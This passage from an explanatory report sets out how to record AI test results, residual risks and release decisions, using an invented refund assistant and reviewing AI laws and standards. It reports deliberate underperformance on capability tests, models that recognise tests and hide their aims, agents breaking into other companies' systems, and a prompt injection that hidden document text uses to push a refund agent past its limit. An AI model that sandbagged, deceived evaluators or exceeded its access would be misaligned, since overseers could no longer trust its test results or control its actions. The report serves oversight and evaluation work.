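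| The shop never refunds an order twice | Inspection and testing of the payment software's rule |
| The underlying model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests with strong elicitation, and the assumptions that attackers could bring out no more and that the model didn't underperform |
| The underlying model has no hidden objective | Evidence from internals, and the assumption that the methods would detect an unfamiliar objective |

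The assumption about underperformance is included because people can prompt or train language models to do selectively worse on tests of dangerous abilities, according to research that Konrad and colleagues cite. No current method can establish that a model has no hidden objectives. The shop has no access to its supplier's model and no need to make that claim, so its record should leave it out.

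## Stating the remaining risks and the release decision

The manager of the invented shop now has version B's test results and a list of the claims they can support. The record must also state what could go wrong once customers use the assistant, so that somebody can accept or reject those risks. Writing only "some risks remain" would not help the manager decide whether to release version B, limit it or send it back, because the same is true of every product on sale.

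### The parts of a usable statement

A usable statement of remaining risk covers one harm and starts with what the harm is and who bears it. "Refund errors" is too broad because it includes both undue refunds, which cost the shop money, and wrongful refusals, which cost a customer the price of a parcel that never came. A manager who looked only at the shop's losses could approve a system that mainly harms customers.

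The record then gives the likelihood and severity of each risk. It needs to state the basis for each likelihood, because "unlikely" could rest on 2,000 probes, a year of sales records or an employee's hunch. Severity covers the size of the harm, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can undo it. The shop can absorb a mistaken $40 refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

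The statement then lists the safeguards that reduce the risk, with evidence that each one works and is switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any risk statement based on the filters being on would have been wrong about those exchanges.

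The statement lists the untested areas and the assumptions, then names an owner, who must have the power to act, and the events that would reopen the decision. The owner needs an instruction they can follow, such as "Switch off payments after two undue refunds in a week", rather than "We will monitor the situation".

### Known failures, missed failures and untested risks

One remaining failure the shop has measured is version B's refusal of legitimate requests. It refused 70 of the 1,000, and the Wilson formula gives a range of about 5.6% to 8.8% for the underlying rate. The expert testers also found that version A gave a wrong return address, which neither repair dealt with. For each known, unfixed failure, the record gives the measured rate, if there is one, and the reason for releasing the system anyway.

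Version B made no undue refunds in 2,000 hostile probes, but the testing could have missed a weakness. The record therefore gives an upper bound on the rate of undue refunds, which is 0.15% if every probe counts as independent and 7.2% if only the stories do.

Nobody tested frauds that take longer than two days, such as a customer who behaves honestly for a month to build up a good history before lying. A rate can't be calculated from zero attempts, so the entry should read "not tested" and give the reason. Entering zero would be false, and entering a guess would make it look as if the rate had been measured.

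An employee who merged these categories could mislead the manager without writing anything false, for example by reporting "We observed no month-long frauds" when nobody had looked for any. Separate entries also make it clearer what to do next. The programmer can fix the refusals, and the investigator can write more stories to tighten the bound on undue refunds. A cap on payments can limit the losses from month-long frauds even if nobody tests for them.

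### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries use a safety case to explain why a system is acceptable despite its remaining risks, which a list of risks alone doesn't do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this definition and traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Those who write a safety case often draw it as a diagram of linked claims and evidence, assess how confident they are in it, and revise it throughout the system's life.

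Suppose the shop considers a 30-day trial that keeps the $1,000 daily limit on unapproved refunds. The main claim in the trial's safety case is that a new trick could cost no more than $2,000 before staff stop it. The two supporting claims are that the payment software enforces the limit whatever the assistant does, and that staff review every payment the next morning. A further claim is that dishonest stories seldom fool version B. If true, this makes losses less likely, but the $2,000 figure doesn't depend on it.

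The argument becomes more useful when its authors list the objections to it, which specialists call defeaters. Each objection attacks a particular claim.

| Objection | Claim it attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters will invent stories unlike the 40 in the test | Dishonest stories seldom fool version B | Open; serious for this claim, but it leaves the $2,000 figure intact |
| The limit resets at midnight, so a fraud can use two days' allowance before the review | The payment limit | Answered; the $2,000 figure already allows for it |
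| The reviewer may be ill or may only skim the list | The morning review | Partly answered; the shop has named a deputy and planted false refunds in a rehearsal |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a longer table of this kind for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. One objection is that an AI may use strategies no human would, so comparing its abilities with human ones could understate the risk. Another is that barring the safety and security teams from using an AI agent leaves a risk that forbidden use will go undetected. The second is listed as open and moderate, with monitoring as a tentative remedy.

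Many of RobotCorp's objections would defeat the company's argument if it claimed only that its AI is incapable of serious harm. They are less serious because the company also relies on controls that should work even if the AI is capable of such harm. The same is true of the shop's first objection.

A safety case can be well organized and still be wrong. The objections in the RobotCorp example came from an earlier case and from drafting the new one, and authors tend to think of objections they can answer. The shop would learn more by asking its fraud investigator, who already thinks the tests were too narrow, to challenge the argument.

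### How one developer words its conclusion

Anthropic has come close to publishing safety cases for its models. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the company describes its pilot report on sabotage by AI as the first from a leading developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

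Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. These treat misalignment the company knows about separately from misalignment it may have missed. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, which many records assume without stating.

Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic's conclusion from each line alone is weaker, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if no single error could easily undermine all four. However, a model that recognised tests and hid its aims could distort more than one line of evidence,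 and Anthropic lists underestimated evaluation awareness as a limitation.

The overall rating is a word or short phrase, and it has changed over the year. In February, Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, the company changed the rating to "Very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, its summary still listed the alignment risk for Mythos 5 as "very low". After the August report, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

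That last change combines how likely the harm is with how sure the company is of its estimate, and a record should keep these separate. Readers also need to know what evidence would change the rating to "moderate", which a label alone doesn't show. A percentage wouldn't necessarily be better, since nobody has a history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one.

The report is more informative about the quality of its evidence. It covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The shop would face the same problem if every new version passed all 2,000 probes.

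Outside reviews show that a risk rating can be right even when the reasons given for it are poor or a warning sign has already appeared. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A record therefore has to report the current level of risk and, separately, whether any condition for reassessing that risk has been met.

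How much access reviewers have also matters. METR had extensive non-public data for its November review. But for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it describes the situation on 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR agreed on 5 November that the risk was low, but that agreement covers the July models, not anything Anthropic built later.

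Low risk alone doesn't justify a release, because the decision also depends on the system's benefits. The February report from Anthropic ends with a determination that considers risks and benefits together. For the shop, the benefit is that customers get an answer without waiting for a member of staff.

### R-BED and the expiry of evidence

*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) proposes a stricter form of record. Vishal Kumar Srivastava, an independent researcher, published the specification in November 2026, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

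R-BED keeps the test result, the evidence assessment and the release decision as separate records. The test result contains the counts and their uncertainty. The evidence assessment marks each claim as supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The release decision states what the organisation may do, on whose authority and until when. A good test result doesn't automatically change a claim's status, and a supported claim doesn't authorise a release.

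Before testing a claim about a failure rate, the organisation chooses the highest rate it will tolerate. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound is no higher than that rate. The invented shop chose 0.5%, so a bound of 0.15% would support the claim and one of 7.2% would leave it unresolved. Srivastava's formula assumes independent trials, and the shop's probes aren't independent, so the claim for version B is unresolved even though version B never failed.

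Srivastava's worked example is also an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a document led the agent to request a refund above its limit, which refuted the claim that such a document can't override the refund policy. The testers also forced 25 attempts at refunds over the limit. None went through, but the upper bound on the success rate was 13.7%, above the tolerated 10%, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds stayed unresolved. After the company added an independent check on its server, someone outside the development team forced 60 attempts. None went through, and the upper bound fell to 6.0%, which supported the claim.

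Srivastava uses two conventions without reconciling them. The specification gives 29 clean trials as enough for a limit of 10%, which is correct for a one-sided 95% bound. The example uses two-sided intervals, which require 36. A company with 32 clean trials could call the same claim either supported or unresolved, so it has to name its method in the record.

Safeguards need evidence of their own. R-BED distinguishes a control that merely exists from one whose design somebody has reviewed, one whose effect somebody has measured, and one whose measurements an independent party has verified. Srivastava shows why this matters by splitting the expected loss per conversation into three factors:

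expected loss = *P*(failure) × *P*(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

In a hypothetical example, an agent fails 4% of the time, 80% of its failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units of money, so the expected loss is 1.92 units. Adding a server check cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The remaining harms are larger, averaging 70 units, but the expected loss falls to 0.028 units. The model still fails as often as before, so almost all the improvement depends on the check working.

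Two safeguards may also fail together. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail, but only if their failures are independent. If the same trick defeats both, the chance can be as high as 10%.

The formula leaves out harm that occurs when nothing fails, such as when version B correctly applies the thirty-day rule to a present bought early. R-BED records such harm separately, along with deliberate misuse.

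Evidence in R-BED has a date for review and may have a date of expiry. Each item also lists the components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect depends on how much it changed and how critical it was to the evidence:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
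| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the shop's supplier replaced its language model, the result of the 2,000 probes would become invalid, and the claim it supported would go back to unresolved. The result of a payment limit test would remain valid, because the limit doesn't depend on the model. The shop would avoid repeating every test after every change, but only if it had listed the dependencies correctly. Srivastava also concedes that the table doesn't cover many small patches that add up to a large change.

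Eight rules govern the release decision. Among other things, each release must have a named authoriser and an expiry date, and nobody may treat an unresolved claim as safe. The remaining risk must appear as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that nobody could estimate it, "never silently zero". Insurance counts as transferring a loss, not reducing harm.

In Srivastava's example, these rules still block a full release after the successful retest. The company has forbidden unauthorised refunds, and it has no evidence from realistic use that none occur, so it allows a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests. The specification doesn't state how much evidence would be enough to show that such a ban is met, and runs without a violation can lower the bound on the violation rate but not bring it to zero. A company that followed the rule literally might never leave the trial stage unless it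 relied on inspecting the payment software.

Srivastava warns that the rules "check a record, not the world", so a company could follow all eight after running poor tests. The specification lists seven hypotheses for future study, including whether reviewers would agree on a claim's status and whether teams would have the resources to keep such records. Until someone tests these hypotheses, R-BED is best used as a checklist of things a decision-maker might forget.

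### From a failure rate to a number of refunds

Percentages are easier to judge when converted to numbers of refunds. Suppose the invented shop has 100,000 conversations a month and 1% of them, or 1,000, are hostile. Multiplying 1,000 by each possible failure rate gives the expected number of undue refunds a month. The costs assume an average refund of $40.

| Failure rate in hostile conversations | Basis | Undue refunds a month | Cost |
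|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Upper bound if all 2,000 probes are independent | Up to 1.5 | $60 |
| 3% | Upper bound after a clean test with 100 unrelated stories | About 30 | $1,200 |
| 7.2% | Upper bound if each of the shop's 40 stories counts once | About 72 | $2,880 |

These are averages, so a particular month can be worse. With an average of 1.5 undue refunds a month, the shop would see four or more about one month in 15.

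The calculation also assumes that each attacker makes only one attempt, that attackers choose among stories like the 40 tested in similar proportions, and that they remain 1% of customers. Real fraudsters would look for the story that works best and use it repeatedly. Version B resisted all 50 variants of each story, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of 5.8% for any one story. If all 1,000 attackers picked that story, about 58 could succeed, even though the bound on the failure rate for the whole set is 0.15%.

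A successful attack could also attract more attackers. If someone posted a working trick online and 500 people used it, the shop could lose $20,000 before the end of the month. The record therefore needs a figure for a bad case as well as an average. For the trial, the payment limit provides the bad-case figure, because it applies no matter how many people learn the trick.

The known failure affects far more people, so a record that dealt only with fraud would leave out the larger harm. Suppose 10,000 of the monthly conversations are legitimate refund requests like those in the test. At a refusal rate of 7%, version B would wrongly turn away about 700 customers a month, with claims worth $28,000 in total.

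### The shop's risk entry and decision

The manager considers a 30-day trial on 5% of conversations, or about 5,000 conversations. Of these, 50 would be hostile and 500 would be legitimate refund requests. The entry for undue refunds follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and who bears it | The assistant pays money that the order records and returns policy don't support; the shop bears the loss |
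| System | Version B, with a payment limit that the shop added after the probes |
| Likelihood and basis | No failures in 2,000 probes from 40 stories. Upper bound between 0.15% and 7.2% of hostile conversations, so at most 3.6 undue refunds expected in the trial |
| Severity | About $40 each, or $144 in total at the highest bound. Up to $2,000 if a new trick spreads before the morning review |
| Safeguards and evidence | Refund check: switched on during the probes. Payment limit: an accountant forced 60 payments above it, and the software rejected them all. Morning review: staff found all ten false refunds planted in a rehearsal |
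| Not tested | Frauds that take more than two days; no estimate is possible |
| Assumptions | Attackers resemble the 40 stories and make up about 1% of customers; the supplier keeps serving the tested model |
| Status of the claim that at most 0.5% of hostile attempts succeed | Unresolved |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who can switch off payments at any time |
| Reopen the decision if | Staff find two undue refunds in a week; more than 2% of conversations are hostile; the weekly rerun of 100 fixed probes gives a new failure; or anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or payment software |

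Wrongful refusals and the disclosure of other customers' orders need their own entries. Disclosure needs stricter treatment because nobody can reverse it. The manager then records the release decision separately, and that decision must stay within any legal limits on acceptable risk.

| Field | Decision |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited release to 5% of conversations, in English, about orders paid for by card |
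| Reason | Customers get immediate answers, and the payment limit caps the loss from fraud |
| Authorised by | The shop's manager, who neither built nor tested the assistant |
| Conditions | The payment limit and morning review stay in force. The web page shows a button for reaching a person beside every conversation. The order database returns only the signed-in customer's orders, a restriction that held in 60 forced attempts |
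| Known failures accepted | About 35 wrongful refusals, which staff can correct when customers use the button; an occasional wrong return address |
| Disagreement | The investigator considers 40 stories too few for a full release. The manager agrees, and the investigator will write 60 more during the trial |
| Expiry | 30 days after release; payments then stop unless the manager signs a new decision |

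The manager would learn little about fraud from a clean trial, since 50 hostile conversations without a loss are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%. The manager would learn more about the refusals, because staff would see how many of the 35 or so customers reached a person and got their money.

The manager also can't turn the trial into a full release just by changing 5% to 100%. Legitimate refunds would come to about $12,400 a day, so the shop would have to raise the $1,000 limit to perhaps $13,000 or have staff approve most payments. With the higher limit, a new trick could cost $26,000 before the morning review, and the manager would need to decide again whether that is acceptable.

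## What laws and standards require

The invented shop chose what its record would contain and how much risk to accept, but some laws now limit that choice for developers of the most capable models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on what these companies must write down about a model, and six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. Standards bodies are drafting forms and definitions that such records might use.

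### The Model Report in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It states the duties briefly, and a Code of Practice gives the details. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code requires a company to write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting such a model on the market.

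Signing the Code is optional. A company may show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years.

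The Model Report covers at least four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For these and any other risks the company identifies, it must supply all test results relevant to understanding the risk. The report describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares scores across model versions and with human scores where that makes sense. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

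The Code requires the company to attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice prevents the company from picking flattering examples, but five can easily miss rare failures. If the invented shop supplied five random transcripts from version A's 2,000 probes, the chance of including any of the 30 failures would be about 7%. A reader would need about 190 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, ask for a larger sample.

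The description of the system state includes the versions on the market, how their safeguards differ, and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The chapter applies to models, not whole systems, but it requires companies to consider the software that others may build the model into. The report must also explain the company's assumptions about that use. A supplier's Model Report could therefore state that it assumed customers' assistants would be unable to make payments, but the supplier is not obliged to show this passage to the shop.

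### Reasons, updates and readers

The Code requires a Model Report to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. The company sets its own standard of acceptability. It defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and adds a safety margin for problems such as tests that don't bring out the model's full capabilities or safeguards that users get around. A regulator can check whether the company kept to its own tiers, but the Code doesn't specify where the tiers should lie.

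The Code normally requires outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, and for a company that searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that relies on an exception must justify it in the report. Otherwise, it must explain its choice of evaluators and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows.

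A company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If it is acting in good faith, it may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. The interim version contains the reasons for proceeding but not the test results, so customers may be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

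After release, the company must update the report when it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds. Reasons can include further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better method of testing. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

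These rules would cover some, but not all, of the changes made to a model while its name stays the same. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed how the model treated its users. The Code would require an updated report only if that change undermined the case for accepting a systemic risk, such as manipulation, and ordinary flattery might not do so.

The public gets less information than the AI Office. The European Commission's chapter requires companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. Companies keep the fuller documentation for at least ten years.

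Of the Code's chapters, a small business is most likely to use the one on transparency. Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form with the model's version, release date, technical design, approved uses and training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that build on the model must receive the documentation they need within 14 days of asking, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. The shop could request this documentation to fill in part of the supplier's entry in its record, but the form doesn't cover how the model behaves when a customer lies about a parcel.

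### Technical documentation for high-risk systems

The AI Act has a second set of documentation rules, which depend on what a system is for rather than how capable its model is. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark examinations or assess a person's creditworthiness, and to AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

These rules were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

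A provider must draw up the documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years. National authorities can demand it. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, and its passage on testing comes closer to describing a verification record than anything else in these laws. That passage requires the testing procedures, the data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Another article requires the provider to define measures and probabilistic thresholds before testing the system against them.

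The Act also requires a risk management system that continues throughout the product's life. The provider must reduce risks until it judges that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable. Like the Code, the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

A refund assistant isn't on the Act's high-risk list. If the shop serves customers in the EU, its main duty under the Act is to make clear that they are talking to a machine. But if the shop let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, the assistant would be assessing creditworthiness, and the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system. The shop would need new tests for credit decisions, and its record would have gaps even if it documented those tests as carefully as the refund tests.

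| Annex IV and related articles ask for | Would a record like the shop's contain it? |
|---|---|
| The system's version and its relation to earlier versions | Yes; it describes versions A and B and identifies B by a hash |
| Thresholds set before testing | Yes; the 0.5% limit |
| Test logs and signed, dated test reports | Partly; the shop keeps logs, but none of the testers signed a report |
| Changes over the system's life | Yes, if the shop continues the record after release |
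| Accuracy for particular groups of people, and discriminatory effects | No; the shop never compared groups of customers |
| The data used to train the system | No; the shop would depend on its supplier |
| Measures for human oversight | Partly; a morning review and a button for reaching a person |
| A plan for monitoring after release | Partly; the review and the weekly rerun of 100 probes |

The missing comparison between groups would be the most serious gap. A central danger of automated credit decisions is that they refuse loans to one group more often than another, and 2,000 dishonest stories can't show whether this happens.

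For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, with no outside review. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, and products that already require outside certification keep that requirement. A substantial modification of the system triggers a new assessment.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

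Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its published safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

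The law lets developers publish this information in a system card or model card instead of a separate document. It doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Summaries needn't include the number of probes, the grader's accuracy or any transcripts.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a protection readers don't get with voluntary reports. A developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but it must describe the nature of each omission as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, whereas the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide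 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The California report is mainly for the public. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from powerful models that large developers use internally, even if they never sell them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, and the amendments brought its coverage and publication requirements close to those of California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

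The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about records, requiring developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to repeat the procedure. The amendments replaced most of the bill's text with wording modelled on California's. This made verification harder, because outsiders who can't repeat a test have to take a summary of it largely on trust.

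### The White House Accord

There is no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board supervision. The accord is voluntary, so it is morally but not legally binding.

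The companies that signed the voluntary safety pact are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI instead of SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year. Under the terms quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies will work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and will try to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

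The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
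- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, each aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The first deadline is for hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could meet every date without anyone having examined a model. The companies also set the January standards themselves. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says that the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". This wording doesn't specify how a company would measure alignment or what result would count as a failure. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

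Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also doesn't state who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. For instance, an auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is still valid.

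The European Commission's chapter already defines evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted that definition by signing the Code, so they could apply it to the auditors they hire for the White House. The definition still leaves a difficulty, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a financial interest in pleasing the client.

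Two other federal arrangements let officials test models themselves. The consultancy EY reports that in May 2026, CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release. An executive order followed. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes it as a way for national security agencies to get early access to the models most capable in cybersecurity. Participation is voluntary here too, and the government gains no power to approve or block a launch.

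### Standards from NIST and ISO

A law can require "test results" and leave a technical standard to define a good set of results, but few finished standards do that for AI.

NIST's draft on public documentation and its outline for a testing standard belong to a programme of "zero drafts", early texts that NIST gives to private standards bodies for their members to revise. In the TEVV-Athlon draft, even the basic terms are still undecided. CAISI's newer drafts, on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) and on uplift studies, give more practical advice, but they are voluntary.

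NIST's older *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 and also voluntary, is closer to a complete list. It recommends that organisations document their test sets, measures and tools, involve assessors who didn't build the system, and decide explicitly whether deployment should proceed. It also recommends documenting the remaining risks to buyers and users. Organisations can choose what form the documentation takes.

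The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published several relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It calls for documented verification and validation measures, with criteria for their use, and for management to approve accepting any remaining risks. An outside body can certify that an organisation follows the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so a buyer who sees it on the shop's website learns that the shop has a procedure for testing assistants, but not whether version B passed.

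Two standards not written specifically for AI come closer to specifying the record itself. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, on software test documents, includes a completion report that describes the testing done, departures from the plan and the remaining risks. ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories, requires a report to identify the tested item unambiguously, give the method and dates, name whoever authorised it, and state that the results relate only to the items tested. That last statement would be useful in many AI test reports. Both standards need some adaptation for language models, because the models' answers vary and suppliers can change the models without notice.

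ISO and the IEC are also working on the 42119 series on testing AI, including a part on red teaming that is still in preparation. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission has accepted these standards, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

### The instruments compared

The table uses "not set" where an instrument leaves a matter to the company or to a later draft.

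| Instrument | Probe results | System state and changes | Remaining risks | Outside review | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's Model Report | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods and random samples | Versions, safeguards, system prompt; dated log of updates | Estimates, reasons for accepting them, and conditions that would undo those reasons | Required, with two exceptions | Optional way to meet binding duties |
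| AI Act, high-risk systems | Test logs and signed, dated reports | Version and changes over the system's life | Provider must judge them acceptable | Mostly self-assessment for listed uses | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of results on catastrophic risk, from large developers | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Summary of risk assessments | Developer states how far outsiders took part | Binding since January 2026 |
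| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Binding from January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Not set | Not set | Not set | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| NIST documentation draft | Recommended in the detailed template | Model identity compulsory; later changes optional | Known risks, in any risk analysis | Not set | Voluntary draft |
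| NIST testing outline and TEVV-Athlon draft | Definitions still under discussion | Tests should match the system the claim is about | Not set | Not set | Voluntary drafts |
| NIST risk framework | Test sets, measures and tools | Inventory of AI systems | Documented for buyers and users | Assessors who didn't build the system | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Verification measures and criteria | Technical documentation and event logs | Management approves acceptance | Certification of the organisation | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
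| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 | Completion report on the tests | Version of the tested software | Listed in the completion report | Not set | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |

Despite differences in wording, the binding instruments all require a company to assess risks before release, identify the model or system, disclose something about the results, and revisit the assessment when the product changes materially. They also all let the company set its own limit on risk. They differ most in who receives the findings. The fullest account goes to a regulator in Brussels, California's goes to the public as a summary, and under the accord, according to Desai, a committee of the company's own board oversees the findings.

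### What none of them specifies

No instrument in the table sets a minimum number of probes, a maximum failure rate or a required level of confidence, so a company could report "no failures" from 40 attempts or from 40,000. The Code mentions large samples, statistical significance and agreement between graders, but only as examples of how to show that a test is sound.

Leaving numbers out of the laws is partly defensible, because a fixed test would soon be too easy, and an acceptable failure rate for wrong return addresses would be far too high for help with a biological weapon. But this doesn't explain why the laws leave out reporting requirements that could apply to every test. They could require developers to report the number of independent attempts, the grader's measured error rate and an upper bound on the failure rate without setting a value for any of them. The STREAM standard already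 covers much of this in its own field, so such a requirement is feasible.

The instruments also leave a gap in the record of repairs made before release. The Code's log begins with the first update to the report, and California's requirements cover the model the developer is releasing. The AI Act's requirement for "all test reports" might cover the results for a rejected version, but none of the instruments clearly requires the same probes before and after a repair. If the invented shop were subject to all these instruments, it could describe version B in full without mentioning that version A had paid twice for one parcel.

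None of them requires technical proof that the tested system is the released one. The AI Act comes closest by requiring signed test reports, but the signer may be mistaken about which version was released. A developer could record a hash of the model in both the test log and the release log with almost no effort, and the AI Office could then ask the developer to show that the two match.

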